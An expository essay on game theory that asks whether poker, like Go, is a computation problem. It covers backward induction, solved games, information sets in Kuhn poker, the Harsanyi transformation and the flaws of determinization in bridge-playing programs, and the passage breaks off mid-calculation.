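# Whether imperfect-information games such as poker are computation problems

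## In what sense is Go a computation problem?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points, each trying to control more of the board. Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on hands that their opponents cannot fully see. Game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each participant's result depends on what the others do, covers both games. Computer scientists have long used both to test programs that search and learn.

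People often contrast Go with poker. In Go, both players can see the whole board, so the best move follows from the rules and a large enough computer could find it. In poker, each player lacks some of the facts, which seems to leave nothing definite to calculate. A common reply is that one can model the unseen cards as part of the game's state, and that poker then becomes a matter of calculation too. Whether this reply works depends partly on what "a matter of calculation" means in Go, where nobody disputes that the description applies.

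A computation problem, such as multiplying two whole numbers, has a finite description, a precisely defined answer, and a procedure that always finishes and produces the answer from the description. In Go, the description is the rules and a position, and the answer is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. Discussions of such problems often confuse whether an answer exists, whether a procedure could find it given unlimited time and memory, and whether anyone has found it. For Go on the full board, an answer exists and a procedure could find it, but nobody has. Complexity theory addresses the separate question of how fast the work grows with the size of the board.

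### The value of a position

A game tree is a diagram of every possible course of play. It starts at the opening position and branches with each legal move, and every branch ends at a finished game with a result. Each point in the tree corresponds to a world state, the full situation in the game, including anything hidden from some players. A strategy is a rule for what a player does wherever that player may have to move. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is always the other's loss, so a single number, such as Black's winning margin, records the result for both. The value of the game is that number when both sides play as well as possible.

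The tree for full-sized Go is finite. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 arrangements of stones, a number with 173 digits. A common rule called positional superko forbids players from recreating any earlier arrangement, so every game must end.

Backward induction finds the value of a game by working from the ends of its tree to the beginning. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes a chess-like example. White can play a quiet move, which wins a pawn whatever Black replies, or a risky move, which wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one. If a pawn is worth 1, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and the game stops after Black's reply, Black answers the risky move with the reply that gives White −9 rather than +5. Every reply to the quiet move gives White +1. White therefore plays the quiet move, and the value of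 the game is +1.

Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes the general rule in one line. Let V(p) be the value of position p for the player about to move. If the game is over at p, V(p) is the payoff. Otherwise

V(p) = max over m of −V(p·m),

where m runs through the legal moves and p·m is the position after move m. The minus sign switches from one player's point of view to the other's. Where luck intervenes, as with the dice in backgammon, the rule takes an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their known probabilities. Chance alone therefore does not stop the calculation.

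The first proof by backward induction seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, though textbooks commonly trace the method to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. His 1913 article on chess contains what historians regard as the first formal theorem of game theory, but Schwalbe and Walker (1997), who translated it in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found no backward induction in it. Harold Kuhn first linked Zermelo's name with the method in 1953.

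Zermelo asked whether the value of a position could be "determined or at least defined" objectively, without appeal to notions such as the perfect player. His answer was that White can force a win within r moves exactly when there is a non-empty set of continuations, all ending in a White win within r moves, that includes a continuation for every alternative Black might have chosen. If there is no such set, the position is drawn when there is a similar set of continuations in which White holds out indefinitely, and otherwise lost. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) gives the modern theorem that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. It extends this to all two-player games with alternating moves, complete information and a finite number of stages.

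The recursion depends only on what can happen after p, not on the moves that led to it, so two games that reach the same position have the same value from there on. In 1928–29 the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár compared strategies that use only the current position with strategies that use the whole history. Schwalbe and Walker report that Kalmár showed that if a player can win from a position by using the history, the player can also win from it without the history.

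This holds only if "position" includes everything that the rules refer to. Zermelo, writing about chess, already counted two identical boards as different positions if a different side was to move or if one side had already castled. In Go under positional superko, a capture may be legal in one game and illegal in another with the same stones, because only the second game has passed through the board that the capture would recreate. Kharma and Schintke (2026) point out in *Solving Go under Positional Superko* that the same board can then have different values, and the remedy is to include the set of earlier boards in the world state. Go itself therefore depends on the redefinition that the reply about poker recommends. Even in Go, this redefinition can make the search much larger. On a three-by-seven board, Kharma and Schintke's program needed 664 billion search steps when it reused results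 only between positions with identical histories, and 112 million when a theorem let it reuse them more widely.

Both players, however, already have the record that was added to the state. A Go player who is unsure of a move has every relevant fact, and enough calculation would remove the doubt.

### Solved games and superhuman programs

A proof that a game has a value, or that a procedure could find it, can still leave the value unknown. Takizawa sets out several degrees to which researchers consider a game solved. An ultra-weak solution establishes the value of the opening position without necessarily showing how to achieve it. The usual example is the board game Hex, where a short argument proves that the first player can win without identifying the winning moves. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the value against any replies. A strong solution gives the value and the best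 play at every position that legal moves can reach, including those that follow blunders.

A program can play a game very well without solving it, as checkers shows. Chinook, written by Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta, won the world championship in 1994 by using rules of thumb to guess good moves, according to Science News. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) announced that perfect play leads to a draw, after dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Othello has roughly 10^28, and *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that it too is a draw under perfect play. This is a weak solution, and it required searching far fewer positions than earlier estimates had suggested.

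Chess has no known solution, though programs have outplayed the best humans for decades. Some smaller variants have been solved. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a five-by-five board is a draw, and the proof is short enough for a person to check in full.

Kharma and Schintke's results of October 2026 are the most advanced so far in solving Go. Researchers now know the value of every rectangular board with at least two rows and no more than 30 points. On five by five, Black takes the whole board, and the new program proves this in 16 minutes using six processor threads. On five by six, Black wins by 4 points, and the two halves of that proof took about 19 hours on a machine with 192 threads. Kharma and Schintke estimate that six by six would take about 50 days on the same machine. In their data, the computation needed grows about tenfold for every two or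 three points added. If that rate held up to 361 points, the full board would take more than 10^100 times as much computation as five by six, so adding machines would not be enough to solve it.

The values also depend on the rules. On a four-by-seven board, Black wins all 28 points under a simpler repetition rule but only 12 under superko. This doesn't contradict the theory, because different rules define different games, but Go has no definite value until the rules are specified.

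AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, did not solve Go or try to. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) describes its two main parts. The first is a tree search that simulates continuations from the current position and adds promising branches. The second is a pair of learned functions, trained first on human games and then on games the program played against itself. One function estimates how good a position is, and the other suggests which moves deserve attention. The search uses the estimates in place of the parts of the tree it never reaches. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that DeepMind's engineers put the probability of a human choosing AlphaGo's famous move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000. That figure measures how unusual the move was by human standards, but whether the move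 was perfect is unknown because nobody has computed the exact value of the position.

Matches against people don't settle such questions either. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the Go program KataGo by two games to one. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth a lead of about 18 points in the deciding game, and that KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. A flawless player can lose from that far behind if the opponent's mistakes give up fewer points than the lead. The result is therefore some evidence about the gap between Shin and KataGo, but very little about the gap between KataGo and perfect play.

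### What changes when a move is hidden

Go, chess, checkers and Othello are games of perfect information because every player, when moving, knows everything that has happened so far. In a game of imperfect information, some player must move without knowing some of what has happened. Poker is the standard example, since the deal is an event in the game and each player sees only part of it. Game theorists distinguish perfect information from complete information, which means that everyone knows the rules, the payoffs and the kinds of player involved. Poker, as theorists usually model it, has complete but imperfect information. A sealed auction has incomplete information because no bidder knows what the item is worth to the others, so the bidders don't know each other's payoffs.

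Matching pennies is a very small game that shows the difference from Go. One player, the hider, sets a coin to heads or tails under a hand, and the other, the guesser, calls heads or tails. A correct call wins the guesser one unit from the hider, and a wrong call loses one. (In the usual version both players act at the same moment, which is equivalent because neither knows the other's choice.) The tree has two moves, like the chess example. If the guesser could see the coin, backward induction would give the rule of calling heads when it shows heads and tails when it shows tails, and the hider would lose one unit every time. The guesser cannot follow that rule when the coin is hidden, because the two situations look the same to the guesser and one rule has to serve for both.

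No fixed choice works for either player. A hider who always chooses heads loses every round to a guesser who notices, and a guesser who always calls heads is just as easy to beat. The way out is a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to the available actions and leaves the choice to chance. Suppose the hider chooses heads with probability p. A guesser who always calls heads then wins, on average,

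p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

units per round, and one who always calls tails wins 1 − 2p. Unless p is exactly one half, one of these numbers is positive. At one half both are zero, and the guesser can do nothing to improve on that. The same reasoning applies to the guesser's probabilities.

When both players choose heads and tails with equal probability, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average result of equilibrium play is called the value, which is zero here. A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent could win on average by responding in the best possible way than under equilibrium play. If a hider chooses heads 60 per cent of the time, a guesser who always calls heads wins 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units per round on average, so the hider's exploitability is 0.2. For a pair of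 strategies, Schmid and colleagues average the two players' exploitabilities, so this hider and a guesser who chooses evenly have a combined score of 0.1.

Schmid notes that games of perfect information always have an optimal strategy that involves no randomness, whereas games of imperfect information often require it. Matching pennies, a game of imperfect information, is still a computation problem, because its input is a finite table of payoffs and its output is a value and a pair of strategies. The guesser can calculate how to play but not which way up the coin lies, whereas a Go player can see the whole board.

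### Three ways to put the unknown into the state

The proposal to model the unknown as part of the state can mean at least three things, and each makes a difference even in matching pennies.

A description of the game may cover the whole situation, including the hidden parts. In poker, the world state then lists every player's cards, the undealt cards and the bets so far, just as the world state of the coin under the hider's hand is "heads" or "tails". An outside observer who could see everything could follow the play from state to state, and every ending has a definite payoff, so the game is a precise mathematical object. But a player can't use this description alone to choose a move, because the player doesn't know which state is the actual one. A usable description must also record which positions each player cannot tell apart. Game theorists call these groups of positions information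 sets.

An experienced Go player may have a more practical idea in mind, which is to guess the hidden cards, work out the best play as if they were face up, repeat this for many guesses and average the results. Computer scientists call this determinization. With the coin, a guess of heads leads to the call "heads" and a guess of tails to the call "tails", and both calls are correct for the glass table.

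The most ambitious version replaces the unknown fact with the players' beliefs about it, expressed as a probability for each possibility. Computer scientists call such a distribution a belief state. For card games, Schmid and colleagues use a public belief state, which combines what everybody has seen with the probabilities of each player's possible private information. A player can reason from these probabilities without knowing the cards, so this version avoids the trouble with the glass table. But the probabilities depend on the players' strategies, whereas the earlier boards that Go players add to the state can be copied from the record of the game. A guesser who puts the chance of heads at 60 per cent is relying on the hider's strategy, which is part of what the calculation was supposed to find.

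## How are hidden cards written into the description of a game?

Harold Kuhn argued in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory already covers poker, although many people think the game is a contest of psychology, because players bluff, and that mathematics cannot deal with it. Kuhn conceded that real poker was too complex to analyze completely at the time, but called that complexity "computational". To show what the theory could do, Kuhn reduced poker to three cards and one possible bet, and found every optimal strategy for the simplified game.

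Kuhn's small game is a good place to see how a description can include cards that some players cannot see.

### The deal as a move

Game theorists call a game in tree form an extensive-form game. For Go, the tree needs only the player who moves at each position, the legal moves, and the result at each ending. Poker also has a deal, which no player chooses, so theorists treat it as a chance move, a point in the tree where each branch has a known probability. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, describe chance as an extra player whose strategy is fixed and publicly known. Chance moves don't always hide information. The dice rolls in backgammon are chance moves that everyone sees, while in poker each player sees only some of the cards dealt.

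Poker was among the first games that theorists treated in this way. According to Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, von Neumann and Morgenstern devoted a section of their 1944 book to models of poker with either simultaneous or alternating bets. Kuhn gave the tree its standard form in a 1953 paper that Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) call seminal. Most work on poker uses trees, though Heymann and colleagues propose a description that doesn't need to spell out the order of play.

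### Kuhn poker

Kuhn numbered the three cards 1, 2 and 3, and later authors use a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip, the ante, into the pot and takes one card. The third card stays face down. The first player can check, which means betting nothing, or bet one more chip. A player who faces a bet can fold, giving up the ante, or call by matching the bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The betting can go in only five ways:

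| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | | higher card wins 1 chip |
| checks | bets | folds | second player wins 1 chip |
| checks | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 chips |
| bets | folds | | first player wins 1 chip |
| bets | calls | | higher card wins 2 chips |

The tree begins with the deal. The first player may receive any of the three cards and the second player either of the other two, so this chance move has six branches, each with probability 1/6. The same five betting sequences can follow every deal, so the tree has 30 endings. Each deal also leads to four decision positions: the first player's opening move, the second player's reply to a check, the second player's reply to a bet, and the first player's reply when a bet follows a check. This makes 24 decision positions in total.

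Both players' cards are part of the world state at each of these positions. If the players could see all the cards, backward induction would solve the game in a few minutes on paper. A description of the real game must also group the positions into information sets, an idea that goes back to von Neumann's work on poker. A first player who holds the queen at the start of the betting cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so those two positions form one information set.

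A player's information set in Kuhn poker depends on the player's own card and the bets so far. The first player can hold any of three cards and can face a decision at two stages, which gives six information sets. The second player also has six, because they can hold any of three cards and face either a check or a bet. The total is twelve, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) also finds in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, so the game's 24 decision positions fall into twelve pairs.

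A player must choose the same action, or the same probabilities of each action, at every position in an information set. Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses one chip whatever the first player holds. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king. With the cards face up, the second player would call against the jack and fold against the king, but the two positions are in the same information set, so a single rule has to cover both. The restriction doesn't matter when the second player holds the king, because no card can beat it and the player should call any bet.

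The grouping of positions into information sets is as much a part of the game as the moves and payoffs. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a one-player game. Chance flips a fair coin, the player names a side, and a correct answer scores 1. A player who sees the coin has two information sets with one position in each, and scores 1 every time. A player who doesn't see it has one information set with two positions, and scores 0.5 on average whichever side they name. The two versions have the same tree and payoffs, so the difference in value comes only from the grouping.

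### Strategies and memory

A complete plan for Kuhn poker specifies an action for each information set. Garrido-Merchán counts 2^6 = 64 such plans for each player. Kuhn counted 64 for the second player but only 27 for the first, because a first player who opens with a bet never has to choose between folding and calling later. The first player therefore has three distinct ways to play each card: bet, check and then fold to a bet, or check and then call a bet. With three cards, that gives 3^3 = 27 plans.

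A player who wants to be unpredictable can use a mixed strategy, which means choosing one of these plans at random before the game and following it throughout. Alternatively, the player can use a behaviour strategy, which means making a separate random choice at each information set during play. In Kuhn poker, a mixed strategy needs a probability for each of the 64 plans, while a behaviour strategy needs only six numbers, such as the probability of betting with the jack at the start.

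A player has perfect recall if they never forget an earlier action or anything they learned earlier in the game. Formally, all the positions in an information set must share the same record of that player's previous information sets and actions. Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy, the shorter description, without changing the probability of any ending, whatever the opponents do.

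Without perfect recall, randomizing at each move can give worse results than randomizing once before the game. Suppose a player must choose left or right twice, wants the two choices to match without being predictable, and forgets the first choice before making the second. With a mixed strategy, the player can toss one coin before the game and use the result both times, so the choices always match. If the player tosses a new coin at each move, they match only half the time. Kovařík and colleagues argue that no game against people in the real world can have rules that force a player to forget, so researchers usually assume perfect recall. Human players do forget cards, but the rules of poker don't require it.

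### Private and public observations

The classical game tree records which positions a player cannot tell apart when it is that player's turn to move. Kovařík and colleagues point out that it leaves out what players know while they wait for their turn, when they learned it, and whether the others saw them learn it. In Kuhn poker, for example, the tree and its information sets do not directly record that both players hear every bet.

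They therefore start from a different description, which they call a factored-observation stochastic game. In each of its world states, the players whose turn it is choose their actions, and the game moves to a new state with known probabilities. Each player then receives a private observation, and everybody receives a public one. At any moment, a player's knowledge is the sequence of that player's own observations and actions. In Texas hold'em poker, Schmid treats a player's own cards as private observations, and the shared cards on the table and all the bets as public ones.

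Hidden cards can be treated as part of the game's state, which contains all the cards, while observations determine what each player learns about that state. Kovařík and colleagues prove that any game described this way can be unrolled into a tree with information sets and perfect recall. They also prove the converse for trees with perfect recall and a consistent order of events, so the two descriptions cover essentially the same games.

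Recovering observations from a tree is harder, because different patterns of public information can produce the same classical tree. Kovařík and colleagues tested the best existing method of reconstructing public information on a hand of limit Texas hold'em in which both players made only the default bets. One would expect twelve public stages in such a hand, but the method found five, and these did not match the rounds of the game.

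The loss matters because public information makes it possible to split a large game into smaller parts. When a player turns a card face up, everybody sees it and knows that everybody else has seen it, so all the players can rule out situations that don't fit the card, both in their own reasoning and in their reasoning about each other. Two people can also know the same fact without its being public. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a traveller who knows that a friend would be happy to come to the airport, while the friend knows that the traveller would like a lift. If they have never discussed it, the traveller should probably take a taxi.

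### When players do not know the game itself

Poker players know the rules and everyone's goals, but people in business, war and bargaining often don't. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. One firm's best price depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, what it believes the rival believes about the firm's own costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

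Harsanyi solved this by adding a chance move at the start of the game, a method economists now call the Harsanyi transformation. In the price example, four random events happen before either firm chooses. Two determine the firms' costs and finances, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Both firms know the joint probabilities of all four events, but each observes only the outcomes that concern its own costs and its own information. A player's private information is called the player's type. The game of incomplete information thus becomes one of complete but imperfect information, like poker, with each firm's type corresponding to a player's hidden cards.

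The transformation also applies when players are uncertain about things other than costs, such as the results of their actions, what the others want, or which actions the others can take. Harsanyi showed that all of these can be treated as uncertainty about payoffs. For example, if a player cannot take some action, one can describe the action as available but with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it.

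All players must start from the same probability distribution over types, called the common prior. Harsanyi required each player's beliefs about the others, given that player's own type, to match the conditional probabilities derived from this distribution. If the players' beliefs do not fit together in this way, no single opening lottery can represent them all. The common prior is a strong assumption and has drawn objections.

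Garrido-Merchán gives a small example in which the result depends on the prior. One firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, already serves. The entrant is either strong or weak and knows which. If it enters, the incumbent must fight or accommodate without knowing the entrant's type. Each cell in the table gives the entrant's payoff, followed by the incumbent's.

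| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong entrant enters | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| Weak entrant enters | −2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Entrant stays out | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

A strong entrant always does better by entering. Let μ be the prior probability that the entrant is strong, and suppose that a weak one enters as well. Fighting then earns the incumbent

−μ + 2(1 − μ) = 2 − 3μ

on average, while accommodating earns 1. Fighting is better only if μ is below 1/3. At μ = 0.6, fighting earns 0.2, so the incumbent accommodates. Knowing this, both types enter, and the weak entrant earns 2 because the incumbent might be facing a strong one.

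This result does not hold at μ = 0.2. If both types enter, the incumbent fights, so a weak entrant prefers to stay out. But if only strong entrants enter, the incumbent accommodates, so a weak entrant prefers to enter. No fixed choices are stable. In equilibrium, the weak entrant enters half the time, and the incumbent fights half the time. Entry then comes from a strong type with probability 0.2 and from a weak type with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so an incumbent who sees an entry believes the entrant is strong with probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. With that belief, the incumbent expects the same payoff from fighting as from accommodating. A weak entrant also averages zero from entering, the same as from staying out. Changing only the prior, from 0.6 to 0.2, has replaced fixed choices with random ones, and the weak entrant now behaves like a poker player who sometimes bluffs.

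The opening lottery that sets the entrant's strength doesn't physically take place, unlike the deal in poker, where a dealer shuffles the cards and anyone can check the probabilities by counting them. Harsanyi called the lottery a highly schematic picture of the social process that brings particular players together, and suggested imagining that chance picks each player from a population of possible ones. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed another version in which every type is a separate player from the outset. The entry game would then have three players: the strong entrant, the weak entrant and the incumbent.

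Someone who faces an unknown environment alone can use the same device. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a gambler who has three pulls to divide between two slot machines. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.5. The other pays 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, and the gambler regards every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Chance can draw the unknown probability at the start, like a hidden card. Three pulls of the familiar machine earn 1.5 on average. The best plan is to try the unknown machine first, stay with it if it pays, and otherwise switch. The first pull pays half the time, and after a success the chance of a payment on each of the other two pulls is 2/3. The plan therefore earns, on average,

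½ × (1 + 2/3 + 2/3) + ½ × (0 + ½ + ½) = 5/3.

The extra 1/6 is the value of what the gambler can learn from the first pull.

### From a description to a solution

The description of Kuhn poker is now complete, with one chance move, twelve information sets and thirty endings with known payoffs. For any pair of strategies, the first player's average result can be calculated as the sum of P(z) · u(z) over the thirty endings, where P(z) is the probability of reaching ending z and u(z) is the first player's payoff there. P(z) is 1/6, the probability of the deal, times the probabilities of the actions that lead to z. The average result in full-sized poker is a sum of the same kind with vastly more terms.

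Backward induction needs something more. It needs a value for each position before anybody has specified the strategies. Take again the second player who holds the queen and faces a bet, and let q be the probability that the first player has the jack. Calling earns 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2 on average, and folding earns −1, so calling is better when q is above 1/4. The deal alone makes the jack and the king equally likely, but the bet is evidence about which one the first player holds. If the first player always bets with the king and bets with the jack a fraction b of the time, then

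q = b / (1 + b),

and q is above 1/4 only if b is above 1/3. The right answer to the bet therefore depends on how the first player would have played a different card, in a branch of the tree that this hand may not be on. The best choice of b, in turn, depends on how often the second player calls.

Backward induction works in Go. It also works for the gambler with the two machines if the calculation tracks the gambler's beliefs, because the results of the pulls determine those beliefs and the machines do not adjust their payments to mislead anyone. A poker opponent may adjust their play to mislead. For games with types, Harsanyi noted that constructing the equivalent game is only a partial answer, because one must still define what counts as its solution.

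## Why not guess the hidden cards and then play as in Go?

Backward induction would work in poker if every card lay face up, and computers can solve many face-up card games quickly. Determinization takes advantage of this. Ginsberg (2001), in *GIB*, gives the procedure for bridge in three steps:

1. Deal the unseen cards at random many times, keeping only deals that fit the bidding and play so far.
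2. For each possible move m and each deal d, calculate s(m, d), the result of making that move if everyone then plays perfectly with all the cards face up.
3. Choose the move with the highest total of s(m, d) over all the deals.

Computer scientists also call this method Perfect Information Monte Carlo search, because "Monte Carlo" refers to methods that use random samples. David Levy suggested it for bridge in 1989. The method is appealing because it is fast. A bridge player can receive any of about 635 billion hands, and Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, judged that solving the whole game was infeasible. With all 52 cards face up, Ginsberg's program solved a deal in about a second.

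### Two errors that more guesses do not remove

Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup. A player can stop and take 0.6, or guess which side is up and win 1 if right and nothing if wrong. Guessing wins 0.5 on average, so the player should stop.

Determinization gives the opposite answer. In a guessed world where the coin shows heads, the player goes on, says "heads" and earns 1. In a world where it shows tails, the player goes on, says "tails" and also earns 1. Going on therefore averages 1 over any number of guesses, which beats 0.6. The calculation has taken the best call in each world and then averaged, whereas a real player must settle on one call for both worlds:

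average over worlds of (best call) = 1

best call of (average over worlds) = 0.5

Ian Frank and David Basin called this error strategy fusion in a 1998 critique of the method, which Long and colleagues summarize. The error affects only later moves. For the current move, the method evaluates each choice across all the worlds, so a player who has already gone on would correctly rate each call at 0.5. Strategy fusion does not always lead to a bad move. If stopping paid 0.4, the method would still overrate going on, but going on would be the right choice.

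The same flaw makes information look worthless. Suppose the player can also pay 0.1 to look under the cup before naming the coin. Looking is now the best option, worth 0.9, but the method still assigns a value of 1 to going on without looking. *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing* (2015) describes such methods as ones that "value information at zero".

Frank and Basin's second error, non-locality, concerns the probabilities of the worlds. Long and colleagues illustrate it with a small game tree, restated here with the coin. This time an opponent sees the coin and moves first. The opponent can end the game, winning if the coin shows heads and losing if it shows tails, or pass the move to the player, who must name the coin. An opponent who sees heads will end the game and win, so if the player gets to move, the coin must show tails. A program that assumes heads in half of its guesses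 about the coin rates the two calls equally.

As with the queen in Kuhn poker, the right call depends on a branch the game did not take, in which the opponent saw heads and stopped. A program can try to correct for this by weighting its guesses according to the opponents' earlier behaviour, but then it needs a model of how they play.

### Bridge

Despite these errors, determinization produced the first strong bridge programs. In 1994 the champion Bob Hamman had said that the existing programs "would have to improve to be hopeless". Bridge is played by two pairs. After an auction, one player, the declarer, tries to win a promised number of tricks, or rounds of four cards, while the declarer's partner lays their hand face up on the table.

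Ginsberg introduced GIB in 1998. On 180 problem deals from a commercial training program, GIB solved 100 using samples of 50 deals, while Bridge Baron, an established rival, solved 33. At that year's world championships in France, GIB entered a twelve-problem contest in a field of 34 of the world's best card players. It led at the halfway mark and finished twelfth. Ginsberg reports that all the competing programs then adopted similar methods.

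GIB's mistakes show strategy fusion in a real game. Ginsberg describes a deal with four lines of play against two opponents, West and East. The first works if West holds the queen of spades, the second works if East holds it, the third postpones guessing who holds it, and the fourth works wherever it is. With the cards face up, postponing the guess always succeeds, so the basic method rates the third line as highly as the fourth and chooses between them at random. When the cards are hidden, the third line succeeds only half the time.

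To correct the error in declarer play, Ginsberg had his program look for a single plan that wins on as many of the sampled deals as possible. The program adds deals to a set one at a time, keeping each new deal only if one plan can win on every deal in the set. It then moves the deals it left out towards the front of the queue and tries again. This version solved 163 of the 180 problems. In full matches it gained only about 0.1 International Match Points (IMPs) per deal, whereas an expert outscores an average club player by about 1.5 IMPs per deal. Problem deals depend on the planning that the basic method lacks, so they exaggerate how much the error matters in ordinary play. The same caution applies to the results in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998), where sampling solved 66 per cent of a set of bridge problems and the paper's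 own algorithm solved over 95 per cent.

The improved GIB still treats the defenders as if they could see every card. Ginsberg considered this reasonable in bridge, where defenders signal to each other and soon learn a good deal about the hidden hands. He expected it to fail in poker, where a player has to exploit the opponents' own lack of information.

GIB also weights its guesses. It discards deals on which the players would have bid differently, and if an opponent didn't play a king when that would have been the right move, it lowers the probability that the opponent holds the king. Ginsberg found it impractical to test every earlier card against the card GIB would have played.

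### Which games suit the method

A well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes a case in which averaging over face-up worlds recommends something "no sane person would follow". Long and colleagues wanted to know why the method nevertheless played so well, and they tested it on artificial games whose properties they could control. Each game had two players, eight possible private situations for each of them, eight moves with two options at a time, and a win or a loss at the end. For every combination of settings they generated 10,000 games and matched the method against an equilibrium strategy. They varied three properties:

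- Leaf correlation is the probability that the endings available at the last move all have the same result. When it is low, the last move often decides the game.
- Bias measures how far the endings favour one player.
- The disambiguation factor measures how quickly play reveals the hidden information.

The method did worst when leaf correlation was low, meaning that the last move usually decided the game. A player who could see everything would then nearly always have a winning move left, so early moves seem not to matter. Quick disambiguation helped because the game soon became one of perfect information. When play revealed almost nothing, the method lost little to the equilibrium strategy, but so did a player who moved at random, because luck decided most of those games. Bias had little effect.

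Long and colleagues then measured the same properties in real games. In hearts and in skat, a German game for three players with 32 cards, leaf correlation ranged from 0.8 to nearly 1, and each card played reveals something about the hidden hands. Judging by their artificial games with similar settings, the method would lose only about 0.1 points per game against equilibrium play, on a scale from −1 to 1. A direct check on skat endings also found a small loss. About 15 per cent of skat games are still undecided with three tricks left, and in those the method lost 0.42 tournament points per deal. Over a tournament of 180 deals, that is a total loss of about 11 points, compared with an ordinary spread of 778 from luck.

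Sampling also suits backgammon and Scrabble, as Ginsberg explained in *Monte Carlo Methods* (2000), an article for the magazine Dr. Dobb's. Players cannot find out future dice rolls or tile draws in advance, so the method loses nothing by ignoring the value of that information.

### No reason to bluff

Kuhn poker has a leaf correlation of 0.5 and a disambiguation factor of zero, since no bet directly reveals a card. The game is small enough to work out the effects of determinization by hand. Suppose the second player uses determinization and guesses cards with the probabilities of the deal.

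If this player holds the jack and the first player checks, checking too loses one chip. In every guessed world, the first player has the queen or the king, can see the jack, and would call a bet, so bluffing seems to lose two chips and this player never does it.

If the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, half the guesses give the first player the jack. Calling therefore seems to average zero, and the second player always calls. A first player who knows this bets with the king and never with the jack, and wins 1/6 of a chip per hand on average. Under equilibrium play the second player would win 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the method's exploitability in this seat is 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9.

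In Long and colleagues' experiment, the method lost the same amount, about 0.166, against a best-responding opponent, but earned the full 1/18 against an equilibrium opponent. An equilibrium strategy does not adapt to punish predictable play, so matches against one can hide a serious weakness. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the tests on artificial games share this limitation.

Guessing the hidden cards also stops a player from concealing information, for a related reason. *Mixture of Public and Private Distributions in Imperfect Information Games* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) illustrates this with a tiny version of Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about hidden dice and can challenge each other's claims. Suppose a player whose die shows a one considers claiming a two. The guesses vary the opponent's die but keep the player's own, and in each guessed world the opponent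 sees both dice. The guessed opponent therefore always challenges the lie, so a player using this method never lies. Real opponents who notice this can believe everything the player claims.

Arjonilla and colleagues therefore include some guesses in which the player's own die is different too. With an equal mixture, the player's die shows its true number in 75 per cent of the guesses. Including these guesses lets the program consider lying, and it improved the program's results in their tests. However, the program has more guesses to examine and spends some of its calculation on hands that the player knows to be false. *The Role of Imperfect Information*, a book chapter on game-playing programs, makes the general point that games where everyone can see everything have no moves that gather information or deceive, so solving them cannot show what such moves are worth.

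### When exact values are not enough

Better values would not solve the problem, even if a program stopped treating the cards as face up and used the true value of each position under equilibrium play in the real game. Such values would be enough in Go, where a player who knew the exact value of every position one move ahead could choose the move that led to the best one.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a version of rock-paper-scissors to show that this fails with hidden information. The usual rules apply, except that the winner gains two points instead of one, and the loser loses two, whenever either player chooses scissors. The game is represented as a tree in which the first player chooses in secret and then the second player chooses. The table gives the first player's result.

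| First player | Second plays rock | Second plays paper | Second plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Let r, p and s be the probabilities with which the first player chooses rock, paper and scissors. The second player then earns 2s − p on average from rock, r − 2s from paper and 2p − 2r from scissors. The first player avoids an average loss against every choice only if none of these is positive. This requires r = p = 2s, so the equilibrium strategy for both players is 40 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors.

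Now suppose the first player looks one move ahead and uses the exact equilibrium values. If the second player follows the equilibrium, the position after rock is worth

0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = 0.

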